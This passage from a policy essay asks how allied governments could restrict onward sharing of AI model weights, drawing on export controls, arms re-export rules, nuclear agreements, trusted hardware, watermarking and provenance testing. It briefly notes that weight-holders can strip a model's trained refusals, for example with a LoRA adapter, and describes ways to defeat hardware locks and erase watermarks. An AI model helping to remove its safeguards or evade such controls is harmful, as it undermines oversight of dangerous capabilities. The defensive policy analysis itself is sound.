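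Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

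All these conditions applied to the company that made the model, whereas an intelligence caveat applies to the recipient. The published terms of 30 June set no limits on what a foreign customer could do with Fable 5 once it regained access, beyond any that Anthropic set itself.

The procedure was also less developed than ORCON's, which provides for written reasons and appeals. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details of the security concern. The controls had no end date. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and were not required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments would take part in reviewing an ordinary licence application.

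### Is using a model over a network an export?

Commerce relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports because there is an unacceptable risk that the exports will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

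Applying them to the use of a model was unusual. When someone in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, only the question and the answer cross the border. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had consistently said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June 2026.

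American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If an engineer from Brazil reads secret chip designs in California, the designs count as exported to Brazil. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user of Fable never sees anything comparable to those designs. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

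Commerce's best reply is probably that network access lets users extract part of the technology through distillation. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from deemed exports.

Distillation is a poor justification for an order this broad. A distiller needs a very large number of answers, so a rule aimed at distillation would limit the number of answers or target suspicious patterns of use. Lutnick's order applied equally to a foreign student asking a single question.

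The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that each answer from the model might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Under this theory, it would not matter whether the user has received the model. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not specify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

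The geographical scope was new too. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law just to settle a dispute over whether it already exists.

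Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from control. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether using a model is an export.

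Export law and the third-party rule also define an outsider differently. Under the third-party rule, it doesn't count as onward transfer if B's intelligence service shows A's report to one of its own analysts. Under Lutnick's order, however, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let a customer's own staff in Canada use the customer's existing account.

Most of these objections concern hosted access and would be much weaker if a company shipped the weights themselves. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. So American law probably gives Washington a firmer basis for controlling weights than for what it did in June, though it has not tried to enforce controls on weights.

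### Voluntary review and "trusted partners"

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses the same danger through voluntary measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies were to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covers.

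The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they became mandatory in practice once companies saw what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone, but on 26 June it launched the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials their names. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

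The Center consistently criticizes the administration, but Kessler's testimony supports its argument. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A request is only partly voluntary when the official making it can impose export controls the same day. But OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step and the best route to wider release, so it may have cooperated partly because it expected quick approval.

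For an ally, the important question is whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October. At that point, outsiders did not know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

A scheme for allies had reportedly come up in June at the G7 summit in France, while the controls on Anthropic were in force. If such a scheme named countries in advance, it would be a form of standing consent, similar to the REL TO marking that lists the countries allowed to have an American document. The list would settle who can use a model, but the scheme would also need a rule on whether those countries could pass on what they received.

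### New models and Britain's testers

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release. The institute was among the bodies that helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and wrote that it was working with the government to widen access to partners at home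 and abroad.

A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British testing of Fable before its launch, unless American testers had finished their own tests first each time. The White House reportedly reversed its position in October.

The institute was hoping to receive access, so no recipient could pass anything on. American testers were to receive the same access first. In effect, one recipient was telling the originator when it could share with another. The third-party rule gives recipients no such power. If A sends the detonator report to B, B cannot stop A from also sending it to C.

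The dispute also shows that a clause naming a testing body as part of the recipient does not oblige anyone to supply the model. It only protects the testers once B has the model. To secure access, Britain would need the company to commit to providing it by a certain date and Washington to commit to not preventing it. Intelligence partners do make commitments to share, as Britain and the United States did in their 1945 draft.

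### Whose consent was it?

| Case | Maker of the model | Who claimed a veto | Force | What the foreign party would receive | Was a recipient passing it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Diffusion Rule, 2025** | Any developer of a covered closed model | Commerce Department | Regulation, never enforced | Weights | No actual case, but the rule covered it |
| **SK Telecom, 2026** | Anthropic | White House | Request | Hosted access | No |
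| **June controls, 2026** | Anthropic | Commerce Department | Order with penalties | Hosted access | No; officials feared diversion |
| **British testing, 2026** | OpenAI and Anthropic | White House | Request | Access for testing before release | No |

In each of these cases, the state claimed a veto over a model that a company had made. The third-party rule gives the veto to whoever supplied the information, so applying it literally to Mythos would have left the decision about SK Telecom to Anthropic.

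A closer parallel is the mutual veto in the early British-American agreement, which applied even to intelligence that one partner had produced alone. The US government claimed a similar power over Anthropic's dealings with foreigners. But unlike Britain, which had agreed to the restriction and received the same power over the United States in return, Anthropic had not agreed to the June order and got no comparable power over the government.

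An agreement to share weights would therefore have to deal with two possible originators, the company and its government. Suppose an American company gives a model to the British government, which later wants to give a copy to France. The company might object because France could help a competitor, while the US government might object because it doubts French security. Needing consent from both resembles the joint control that Germany's interior ministry described within the Counter Terrorism Group. The simplest solution is probably for the agreement to name one office to answer requests for both by a deadline, so that Britain doesn't get permission from one and then wait months for the other.

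The June order also took effect easily because foreign customers used hosted models and had no copies of their own. Anthropic received the letter late on a Friday afternoon and disabled the models that night, without needing any foreign customer's cooperation.

Suppose instead that Anthropic had given the weights of Mythos to 15 governments in May. Lutnick could still have prohibited further exports on 12 June and told the governments they no longer had permission to use the model. But their copies would have continued to work. To enforce the order, Washington would have had to persuade each government to delete its copy, and then find a way to check that it had.

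## Could a consent rule stop a partner from passing on model weights?

Allies have already exchanged trained AI models, but the known examples are specialised military models. The clearest record comes from AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. In a trial at a British airfield in April 2023, the three countries swapped models, used them on each other's drones and retrained them in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). The Pentagon official Kimberly Sablon said the aim was to let any of the three use any combination of their datasets, models and platforms (Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*). By 2025 the partners had pooled resources on models that find adversaries in undersea data, and an Australian patrol aircraft had flown with the models on board (Australian Department of Defence's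 *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025)).

These exchanges provide little evidence about consent. The partners developed the models jointly, so no country was the sole originator, and the public accounts do not cover what happens if one partner wants to give a model to a fourth country.

Governments have also installed frontier models on closed networks, mostly in their own countries. In 2024 Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet for American spy agencies, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) began running OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer that it shares with two other nuclear weapons laboratories. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026),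 quoted by van der Weij.

The nearest foreign case, in Singapore, falls between hosted access and a handover of the weights. Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre, even one with no internet connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists three Singaporean government bodies among the early adopters, and one of them told Google that it planned to use Gemini for national security work. An offline system cannot query a model elsewhere, so the weights must be on site. Singapore may still be unable to read or copy them, because Google manages the system and the hardware can keep the weights encrypted.

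Luxembourg has a similar arrangement with the French developer Mistral. Its defence ministry has a contract with the company, and the government says that all the AI from the partnership will run locally, according to The Decoder. All of these deals were between a company and a government. There is no public record of one government giving another the weights of a frontier model, so any consent rule for that case has to be modelled on rules from other fields.

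### Whose consent should count?

If Britain wants to give France a copy of an American company's model, either the company or the American government might claim to be the originator.

American export law offers some help by defining the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control the sending of an item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the exporter of a closed model's outputs is the company that developed and deployed the model. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as well to weights the company sends itself. But the company may still need a licence to export them, so it does not have the final say.

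If only the company's consent counted, Britain would be bound by an ordinary contract. One advantage over the third-party rule is that the company could sue for breach. But the company might approve a careless customer because it pays well, or refuse a careful one because it works with a competitor. Anyone who bought the company would probably acquire the veto too. British officials would also need new contract terms. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* found that the defence ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were built around patents, designs and technical documents, not model weights.

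Requiring consent from the American government alone would be closer to the third-party rule. The government can judge French security better than a company can, and it has more to withhold if Britain breaks the terms. But it might use its veto to put pressure on France over something unrelated, as it used intelligence sharing to put pressure on Ukraine. It might also approve a transfer that gives away a trade secret the company spent billions of dollars developing.

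Requiring consent from both the company and the government protects the interests of both, but makes refusal more likely. If each independently approved 80 per cent of requests, Britain would get permission for only 64 per cent.

The supplying government should probably be the originator and settle the company's objections before the handover. The company could list the competitors that must never receive the weights and agree to accept the government's decision on everyone else. Britain would then have only one body to ask for consent. If the company supplies the weights directly, it should sign the agreement alongside its government.

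### The ammunition Germany could not pass on

Arms exporters have long used consent rules for goods they have physically handed over. Switzerland generally requires buyers to sign a non-re-export declaration, promising not to pass on war materiel without Swiss consent (DW's *Is it time for Switzerland to rethink its neutrality?* (2022)).

Germany had bought 35-millimetre shells from Swiss companies decades earlier, according to Swissinfo. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Germany wanted to send about 12,400 of them to Ukraine for use in Gepard anti-aircraft tanks. Switzerland refused in April and confirmed its position in June. Germany's defence minister wrote again in October, and the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, refused again on 3 November.

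*No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research, 2022) gives two legal reasons for refusing Germany's request. The law of neutrality required Switzerland to treat Russia and Ukraine equally, and Swiss law excluded supplies to any country in an international armed conflict. The government was therefore telling Germany that it had no power to consent. Denmark got the same answer when it asked to send 22 Swiss-made armoured vehicles to Ukraine.

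Despite the restriction, Swiss firms could still sell parts to European arms makers, even if the parts went into weapons that might later go to Ukraine, according to SECO's *Ukraine*, a statement from the Swiss economic affairs secretariat. The Swiss government says that, for certain countries, it generally asks for no declaration if the parts make up less than half the value of the finished product.

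The refusals were unpopular with German politicians and also had consequences in Switzerland. One Swiss lawmaker told Reuters that neighbouring countries had stopped buying Swiss arms because of the export rules (Revill). That was probably an exaggeration, since the government says about 80 per cent of Swiss military exports go to other European countries. Still, parliament relaxed the law in December 2025. Opponents forced a referendum, and voters approved the change on 29 November 2026 with 54.3 per cent in favour.

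*Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026) reports that buyers will no longer have to promise not to send Swiss weapons to conflict zones. *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (Xinhua, 2026) specifies that Switzerland will no longer require consent in every case, but will still demand a declaration when neutrality, foreign policy or security requires one. The amendment also makes it easier to sell to 36 partner states. Direct deliveries to countries at war, such as Ukraine, remain banned.

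The case is encouraging for an originator. Germany badly wanted to help Ukraine and had the shells in its stores, yet it was still asking for permission months after the first refusal. The threat of losing future supplies may have mattered, but Germany had also made a formal promise, and it could hardly have sent the shells secretly after asking in public.

A recipient should find out before signing which requests the originator's own law would force it to refuse. Germany may not have thought much about a war in Ukraine when it bought the shells.

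A breach is more tempting with weights than with shells, for two reasons. Germany would have had 12,400 fewer shells after sending them to Ukraine, but a ministry that copies a model's weights for an ally still has its own. The recipient can also run the model indefinitely and make more copies, whereas an army can fire a shell only once.

### A sample clause

An agreement between governments A and B might therefore read:

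> The originator is the government that supplies the weights, and it answers requests on behalf of the company that made the model. The recipient may keep copies only with the bodies, and at the sites, that the annex lists. Everyone else is a third party, including the rest of the recipient's government. Without the originator's prior written consent, the recipient may not give a third party the weights, any part of them, or the practical ability to copy them. Letting someone put questions to the model is not a transfer of weights. The originator must answer requests within ten working days and give reasons for any refusal. Silence counts as refusal, but the recipient may then appeal to the originator's responsible minister. A new holder must accept these terms in writing before it receives a copy. The recipient must keep a register of all copies, let the originator inspect it, and report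 any suspected loss within 24 hours. These duties last as long as any copy exists, even if the agreement ends.

The annex should include the testers, auditors and courts that need to examine the model. Silence counts as refusal because A can still answer a request later but cannot undo a transfer.

Suppose B's defence ministry has the model and B's domestic intelligence service wants a copy. Under the 1961 British-American letters, the ministry could provide one because the service is not a third government. The sample clause requires A's consent unless the annex already lists the service, because each new site is another place where the weights could be stolen. The service may not need its own copy, since it could send questions to the model on the ministry's machine, much as three American laboratories share the supercomputer at Los Alamos.

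The clause should require consent for each site in advance, not for each transfer of the weights. Sandia Lab News (2025) describes those laboratories training a single model together by exchanging updated weights after every phase, which they could hardly have done if each exchange had needed permission.

If B hires a contractor to maintain the system and the contractor's engineers can copy the weights, the annex must list the contractor. The annex should also require the removal of any contractor that investors from a third country take control of, as the 1961 agreement's rules for companies would. B can avoid much of this by letting engineers work on the machines without access to the unencrypted weights.

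**A cloud host.** B stores the weights in a data centre on its own territory, but a foreign company runs the data centre. This would be a common problem in Britain, where foreign cloud providers own and operate most large-scale computing, according to researchers at the University of Oxford. B might honestly believe it has given the weights to nobody. The clause treats the host as a third party if its administrators can in practice copy the weights, wherever the data centre is. B would then need either A's consent or hardware that prevents the administrators from accessing the weights.

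B's defence ministry might employ a foreign national, such as an Irish engineer. Under a rule based on nationality, like the June 2026 controls, the engineer would need a licence even to ask the model a question.

The sample clause avoids most of this difficulty because asking the model questions is not a transfer. Nationality matters only for the few administrators who could copy the file. But it is unclear under the clause whether an engineer on B's staff is part of the recipient or a third party. To settle this, the annex should require A's approval for each administrator who is a citizen of neither country.

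**A joint command.** B wants to install the model at a NATO headquarters where officers from many countries work. Under the sample clause, the headquarters is a third party even if A is also a NATO member, because A may trust B more than some other members. B might assume otherwise because NATO's own treaty restricts disclosure outside the alliance. A could consent if the headquarters accepted the terms and kept the weights on a closed system. NATO has ordered such a system from Google Cloud for classified work at its analysis and training centre, but the announcement does not mention any particular AI model (Google Cloud, 2025).

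The clause handles these cases reasonably well on paper, but B could still copy the file and tell nobody.

### Could A keep the weights locked?

A could give B the weights in an encrypted file and control the key. Park and Sandhu proposed a similar scheme for documents, in which a report opens only in a trusted program with a licence from the originator.

1. A encrypts the weights and sends them to B.
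2. B loads the file on a machine whose processors have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment. The chip is designed to stop everyone outside that area, including the machine's administrators, from reading its memory.
3. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the hardware and the exact software in the protected area. This is called attestation.
4. A, or a checker that A trusts, verifies the signature and compares the software with an approved version.
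5. If everything matches, A releases the key to the protected area, where the chip decrypts the weights and runs the model. B's staff see only the answers.

If B gave C the encrypted file, C could not run the model, because A would not release a key to C's machine. A could also give B keys that expire each month, so B's copy would stop working if A withdrew consent. A machine with no internet connection could still use this system if couriers carried the attestation out and the key in, but renewals would be slower.

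Companies already sell most of the components. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) announced that customers of one Google Cloud service could have Intel independently check the hardware before the service releases encryption keys. The service also supports Nvidia's H100 chips, which are powerful enough for large AI models. The announcement reports that protection has a minimal effect on performance in another Google product, which uses newer Nvidia chips and was still in preview.

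Lugani and Narjala work for Google, and their announcement is mainly about protecting customers' data from the cloud provider, whereas A needs to protect its weights from the customer. The same technology can do both, and The Paypers reports that Nvidia's version also guards a model's owner against unauthorised access when Gemini runs on a customer's premises. But protecting weights is harder when the machine is in B's own building, because B can open it and take as long as it likes.

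In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted some of the secret keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. With such a key, B could make an ordinary machine look like a protected one, and A would release the weights to a computer that B could read freely. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which B has and an outside hacker usually lacks.

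A could seal the machines, install cameras or station its own staff beside them. This would make an attack harder to hide, but it would also make the arrangement more like hosted access. Locked weights would probably stop a careless official or a dishonest contractor, but they are much less likely to stop a determined intelligence service with its own hardware laboratory.

### Could A tell whose copy leaked?

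If A gives the model to 20 partners and the weights appear online, A needs to know which partner to blame. It could put a different hidden mark in each copy.

A simple method is to choose 1,000 of the model's billions of weights and move each slightly up or down, using a different secret random pattern for each partner. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. When A finds a leaked copy, it compares those 1,000 weights with each partner's pattern. A partner that had nothing to do with the leak should match on about 500 by chance, and would match on 550 or more only about once in a thousand times.

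Suppose the leaker scrambles 600 of the marks by altering the file. The other 400 still match B's pattern, and about half of the scrambled ones match by chance, so B's total is around 700, which is far too high to be a coincidence.

Someone who suspects a mark can do more damage to it. Rounding the model's weights to compress it could erase very small changes everywhere. Partners could also compare their copies and scramble the places where they differ. If two did this, each would still match on about 750 marks, because their patterns agree in about 500 places that they would not know to change. If five did, each would match on only about 530, which A could easily mistake for luck. Making more and larger changes would make the mark harder to erase, but might make the model worse.

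A recipient's employee can leak model weights without the recipient deciding to share them, as a commercial leak shows. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. He did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer, so the case is only weak evidence that marking works.

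Even a perfect mark can show only which copy the weights came from, not whether B gave them to C, an employee sold them or a foreign service stole them. Because A made the mark, B might also suspect A of leaking the copy and blaming B. The two governments could reduce that suspicion by having a neutral body apply the marks and keep the only record of them.

A also has to see the leaked file. In the earlier calculation of when breaking the rule is worthwhile, marking raises the chance of detection only if C publishes the weights or someone obtains C's copy. If C runs the model quietly on its own machines, A might have only the model's answers, which are much weaker evidence of where the model came from.

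### Why can't A recall a leaked copy?

Once C has unencrypted weights, it can run the model without a key, an update or any contact with A. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a study of models with public weights by the NTIA, an American government agency, notes that developers cannot tell when or how foreign users run such models on their own machines. The same is true of a leaked model.

A could ask C to delete the weights, but C could keep an offline copy, and no inspection could rule this out. A court order might remove the file from public websites, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. A also could not rely on the safeguards it had trained into the model. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers have shown that someone with the weights can always find a way around such safeguards.

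Leaked weights lose some of their value as better models appear. If A releases a much stronger model every six months, a copy that leaks today may matter less in two years, at least to rivals who want the best system available. But someone who wants help with a particular cyberattack needs only a model good enough for that attack, and an old copy will be as capable as it was on the day it leaked.

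## Could a consent rule cover fine-tuned and distilled models?

The sample clause covers A's weights and "any part of them", but B probably won't run those weights unchanged for long. Suppose B fine-tunes the model on intercepted messages and gives the result to C. Almost every weight in the new model differs slightly from A's, so B could say it passed on its own model. A would answer that the new model got nearly all its abilities from the old one.

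To prevent this argument, the agreement has to define which derived models B still needs A's consent to share. How much of the original model remains in a derived one depends on how B made it.

### What does each kind of change carry over?

Fine-tuning starts from A's weights and changes them, usually by small amounts. Compression makes the file smaller, either by rounding each weight to fewer digits or by setting the less useful weights to zero (pruning). B adds almost nothing of its own when it compresses a model, so it has little claim to the result.

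B can also leave A's weights unchanged and train a small add-on file called a LoRA adapter. One table of weights in a mid-sized model might be 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. B trains two thin tables with 65,536 numbers between them, 0.4 per cent as many as in the original table, then multiplies them together and adds the product to the original. The adapter contains none of A's weights, but it doesn't work without them.

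The sample clause has a gap for adapters. If A has already given C the model, B can send C an adapter without transferring any part of A's weights. C then has B's version, even if B trained the adapter to remove the model's refusals.

Merging combines models by averaging their weights, for instance 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of another. Developers normally merge models that descend from the same original. B might therefore merge its version of A's model with C's version, and the result would contain A's weights from both versions.

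Distillation carries over none of A's weights, only the behaviour that the new model picks up from the answers.

Thakur and Khoury (2026) measure most of these differences in *Training Leaves Traces*. Their score compares the weights of two models. It is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for models trained separately. They tested it on small language models with about 30 million weights.

| Change | What the new model keeps | Average score against the original |
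|---|---|---|
| **Rounding** | Every weight, less precisely | 0.999 |
| **Adapter added into the weights** | Every weight, plus a small correction | 0.998 |
| **Short fine-tuning** | Weights close to the originals | 0.980 |
| **Pruning 30–70 per cent** | The remaining weights | 0.937 |
| **Distillation** | Behaviour only | 0.002 |
| **None (separately trained model)** | Nothing | 0.003 |

More training weakens a model's resemblance to the original. Meta made Code Llama by training its Llama 2 model much further on computer code, and Code Llama scored only 0.336 for similarity to Llama 2.

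Shared weights are also an imperfect guide to what A wants to protect. A distilled model may have learned the dangerous skill A was worried about, and a pruned model with a score of 0.9 may have lost it.

### What can nuclear agreements add to ORCON?

ORCON could still apply to the CIA's two sentences in the DIA analyst's smuggling study because someone could find them there, but a fine-tuned model has no equivalent passage to identify.

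American agreements on civil nuclear trade come closer to what A needs. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*) requires the recipient to promise not to enrich or reprocess American nuclear material without prior approval. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel. For plutonium, highly enriched uranium and irradiated material, the recipient also needs approval for anything else that leaves the material "altered in form or content".

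This restricts the act of changing the material. A country needs approval to reprocess its fuel even if the plutonium never leaves the building.

The promise also covers material "produced through the use of" what the United States supplied. The plutonium that forms in a reactor was not in the original shipment, but the recipient needs consent because of how it was made. If an AI agreement used the same test, any model that B made using A's model would count as derived, even if the weights had changed.

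The Act also covers know-how. If a country uses sensitive American nuclear technology to build its own plant, the plant is subject to the same conditions. This is the nearest precedent for distillation, in which B trains a new model on the outputs of A's model.

Requiring approval for every change would be slow, and the United States has avoided case-by-case approval for some nuclear partners. In 1978, Japan obtained US approval to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Similar arrangements followed until 1988, when a revised agreement gave Japan 30 years' advance consent for such transfers to Europe.

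India also has consent to reprocess, but it first had to build a new national facility under international inspection. A 2010 arrangement sets the procedures for two such facilities, and a third would need a new arrangement. Similarly, A could give B standing consent to fine-tune A's model at one named laboratory, where inspectors can see the training records.

This precedent is a limited guide because the Act exempts military cooperation from the alteration requirement. The rule therefore comes from civil trade, not from how close allies share defence technology.

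A supplier also has more time to detect the misuse of nuclear material than of a model. Before approving reprocessing at a newer facility, American officials must give the most weight to whether they would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a bomb. But if B fine-tunes away a model's refusals, it can use the result the same day.

### Whose permission does a mixed model need?

A country that burns Canadian uranium in an American reactor needs American approval to reprocess the fuel, and may need Canada's too. Fine-tuning causes the same problem of overlapping consent rights because it combines one state's model with another's data.

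In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov (2000) worked out how to combine restrictions set by parties that don't trust each other. Each data owner attaches a policy listing who may read the data. Anything computed from several sources carries all of their policies, so only people on every list may read the result.

Suppose A lets B and C use its model, and D has shared a set of intercepted messages with B alone. B fine-tunes the model on the messages. A's list of permitted users is {A, B, C} and D's is {B, D}. Only B is on both lists, so only B may use the new model.

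A therefore can't inspect a model that B made from A's own weights. This makes sense for D, because A might get the model to repeat D's messages by asking it enough questions. D can't use the model either, because A never agreed to it.

Each owner can loosen only its own policy. If D adds A to its list, the lists become {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, and A and B may both use the model. Myers and Liskov therefore keep the policies separate instead of storing only the combined result. If B's records listed only B as a permitted user, nobody could tell that D was the one to ask about giving A access.

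Sometimes the combined list of permitted readers is empty. Myers and Liskov give the example of a man who uses a firm's tax program. Only he may read his tax data and only the firm may read its database, so neither may read what the program computes from both. The firm has to lift its restriction on the finished tax form before he can see it. Similarly, if B sent A secret files to fine-tune a closed model on A's servers, neither could hold the new weights until the other agreed.

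If enforced strictly, the policies would also apply to every answer the model gives. B would need D's permission to show C a routine translation, just because D's messages helped train the translator. The agreement should exempt ordinary answers, but perhaps not those that repeat secret training data.

The labels work only on a computer that the recipient can't subvert, as do the licences that Park and Sandhu proposed for ORCON documents. On B's own machines, the labels would only record what B had promised.

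The number of vetoes grows quickly when models are merged. Suppose B merges its version of A's model with C's version, and the two contain data from D, E and F. To give the merged model to a new partner, B needs consent from A, C, D, E and F. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 59 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each would have to agree about 98 per cent of the time.

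The five might not decide independently. If they would all refuse together for the same reason, such as distrust of the new partner, the chance that all five agree could be as high as 90 per cent. Even then, B would have to wait for the slowest of the five to answer.

Standing consent would help most here. D could agree in advance that any partner may use models trained on D's messages, as long as the partner doesn't receive the messages themselves. The partners could also ignore small contributions, such as a model that makes up less than 5 per cent of a merger. This would be easy to administer but a little risky, because a small share of the weights might still carry an important ability.

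### Can A show that a model came from its own?

If B keeps an honest register of derived models, A doesn't need to test whether a model was derived from its own. If B leaves one out, or C offers a model suspiciously similar to A's, A needs evidence that the model was derived from its own.

Thakur and Khoury's test compares weights directly. In the models it covers, each layer adds a correction to the data passing through it. The test multiplies the weight tables at the two ends of that correction to get a single square table, M. Training gives M a strong diagonal in all such models, related or not, so the test subtracts that part:

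R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder R is specific to one training run. For each layer, the test measures how closely the remainders of two models align, then it averages the results across layers.

In the experiment with small language models, the lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004. The researchers also compared Llama 2 with seven public models of the same shape that other developers had trained separately. All seven scored below 0.001, so even Code Llama's score of 0.336 was clearly higher.

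The formal protection against false alarms is weaker than these gaps suggest. The test flags a model if it scores higher than every unrelated model in a comparison group. With seven models in the group, this guarantees only that the chance of flagging an unrelated model is at most one in eight. For a frontier model, A might struggle to find even seven, because the comparison models must have the same number and width of layers.

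A high score also does not show which model came first. If A and B both started from the same public model, their models could look closely related even though neither copied the other.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a small part of each model's file and compares several features of the weights. In a test on 15 public models with eight candidate parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. That is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, even if the comparisons were independent.

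The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. In one case, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published figures. This would let A check B's account of what went into a merged model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports similar success with tests that picked out every related pair among 21 public models. One of the tests can also identify the components two models share, which would be useful if B had transplanted only some of A's layers.

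All of these tests require access to the suspect model's weights. They suit an inspection that B has agreed to, but if C runs the model on its own servers, A may only be able to query it.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models random prompts and counted how often two of them produced the same next word. They flagged a suspect model as related to another if the two agreed significantly more often than the suspect did with a group of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test detected 80 to 90 per cent of true descendants. Of the pairs it flagged, 90 to 95 per cent were correct, but that share would fall if true descendants were rarer than in the experiment.

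That error rate seems too high for accusing an ally. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gets much stronger evidence from the order in which a model saw its training data. Models memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuned versions inherit this pattern. The researchers measured the probability each suspect model assigned to the examples, then checked whether it tended to be higher for those seen later in the original training.

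Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model could match the order only by luck. The tester can therefore calculate the chance of a false alarm exactly. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, that chance was about one in 100 million or less. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

A needs the developer's training record, which is a problem because that record is usually a trade secret. B would also want to check the result for itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

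Heavy retraining and deliberate disguise can weaken all of these tests. Some simpler comparisons of weights fail when someone rearranges a model internally without changing what it does. Thakur and Khoury designed their score to withstand this, but they tested only a few kinds of disguise, and an intelligence service could try others.

A dispute in July 2025 suggests that partners should agree beforehand on how to test whether one model derives from another. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. People argued over the number for days before they saw that unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. A and B could avoid much of this by naming a laboratory and a set of comparison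 models in their agreement.

### What if B copies only the answers?

None of the weight tests can detect distillation, because the new model takes no weights from the original. The clause on onward transfer doesn't cover it either, because B could give C a million of the model's answers and C could train its own model on them without receiving A's file.

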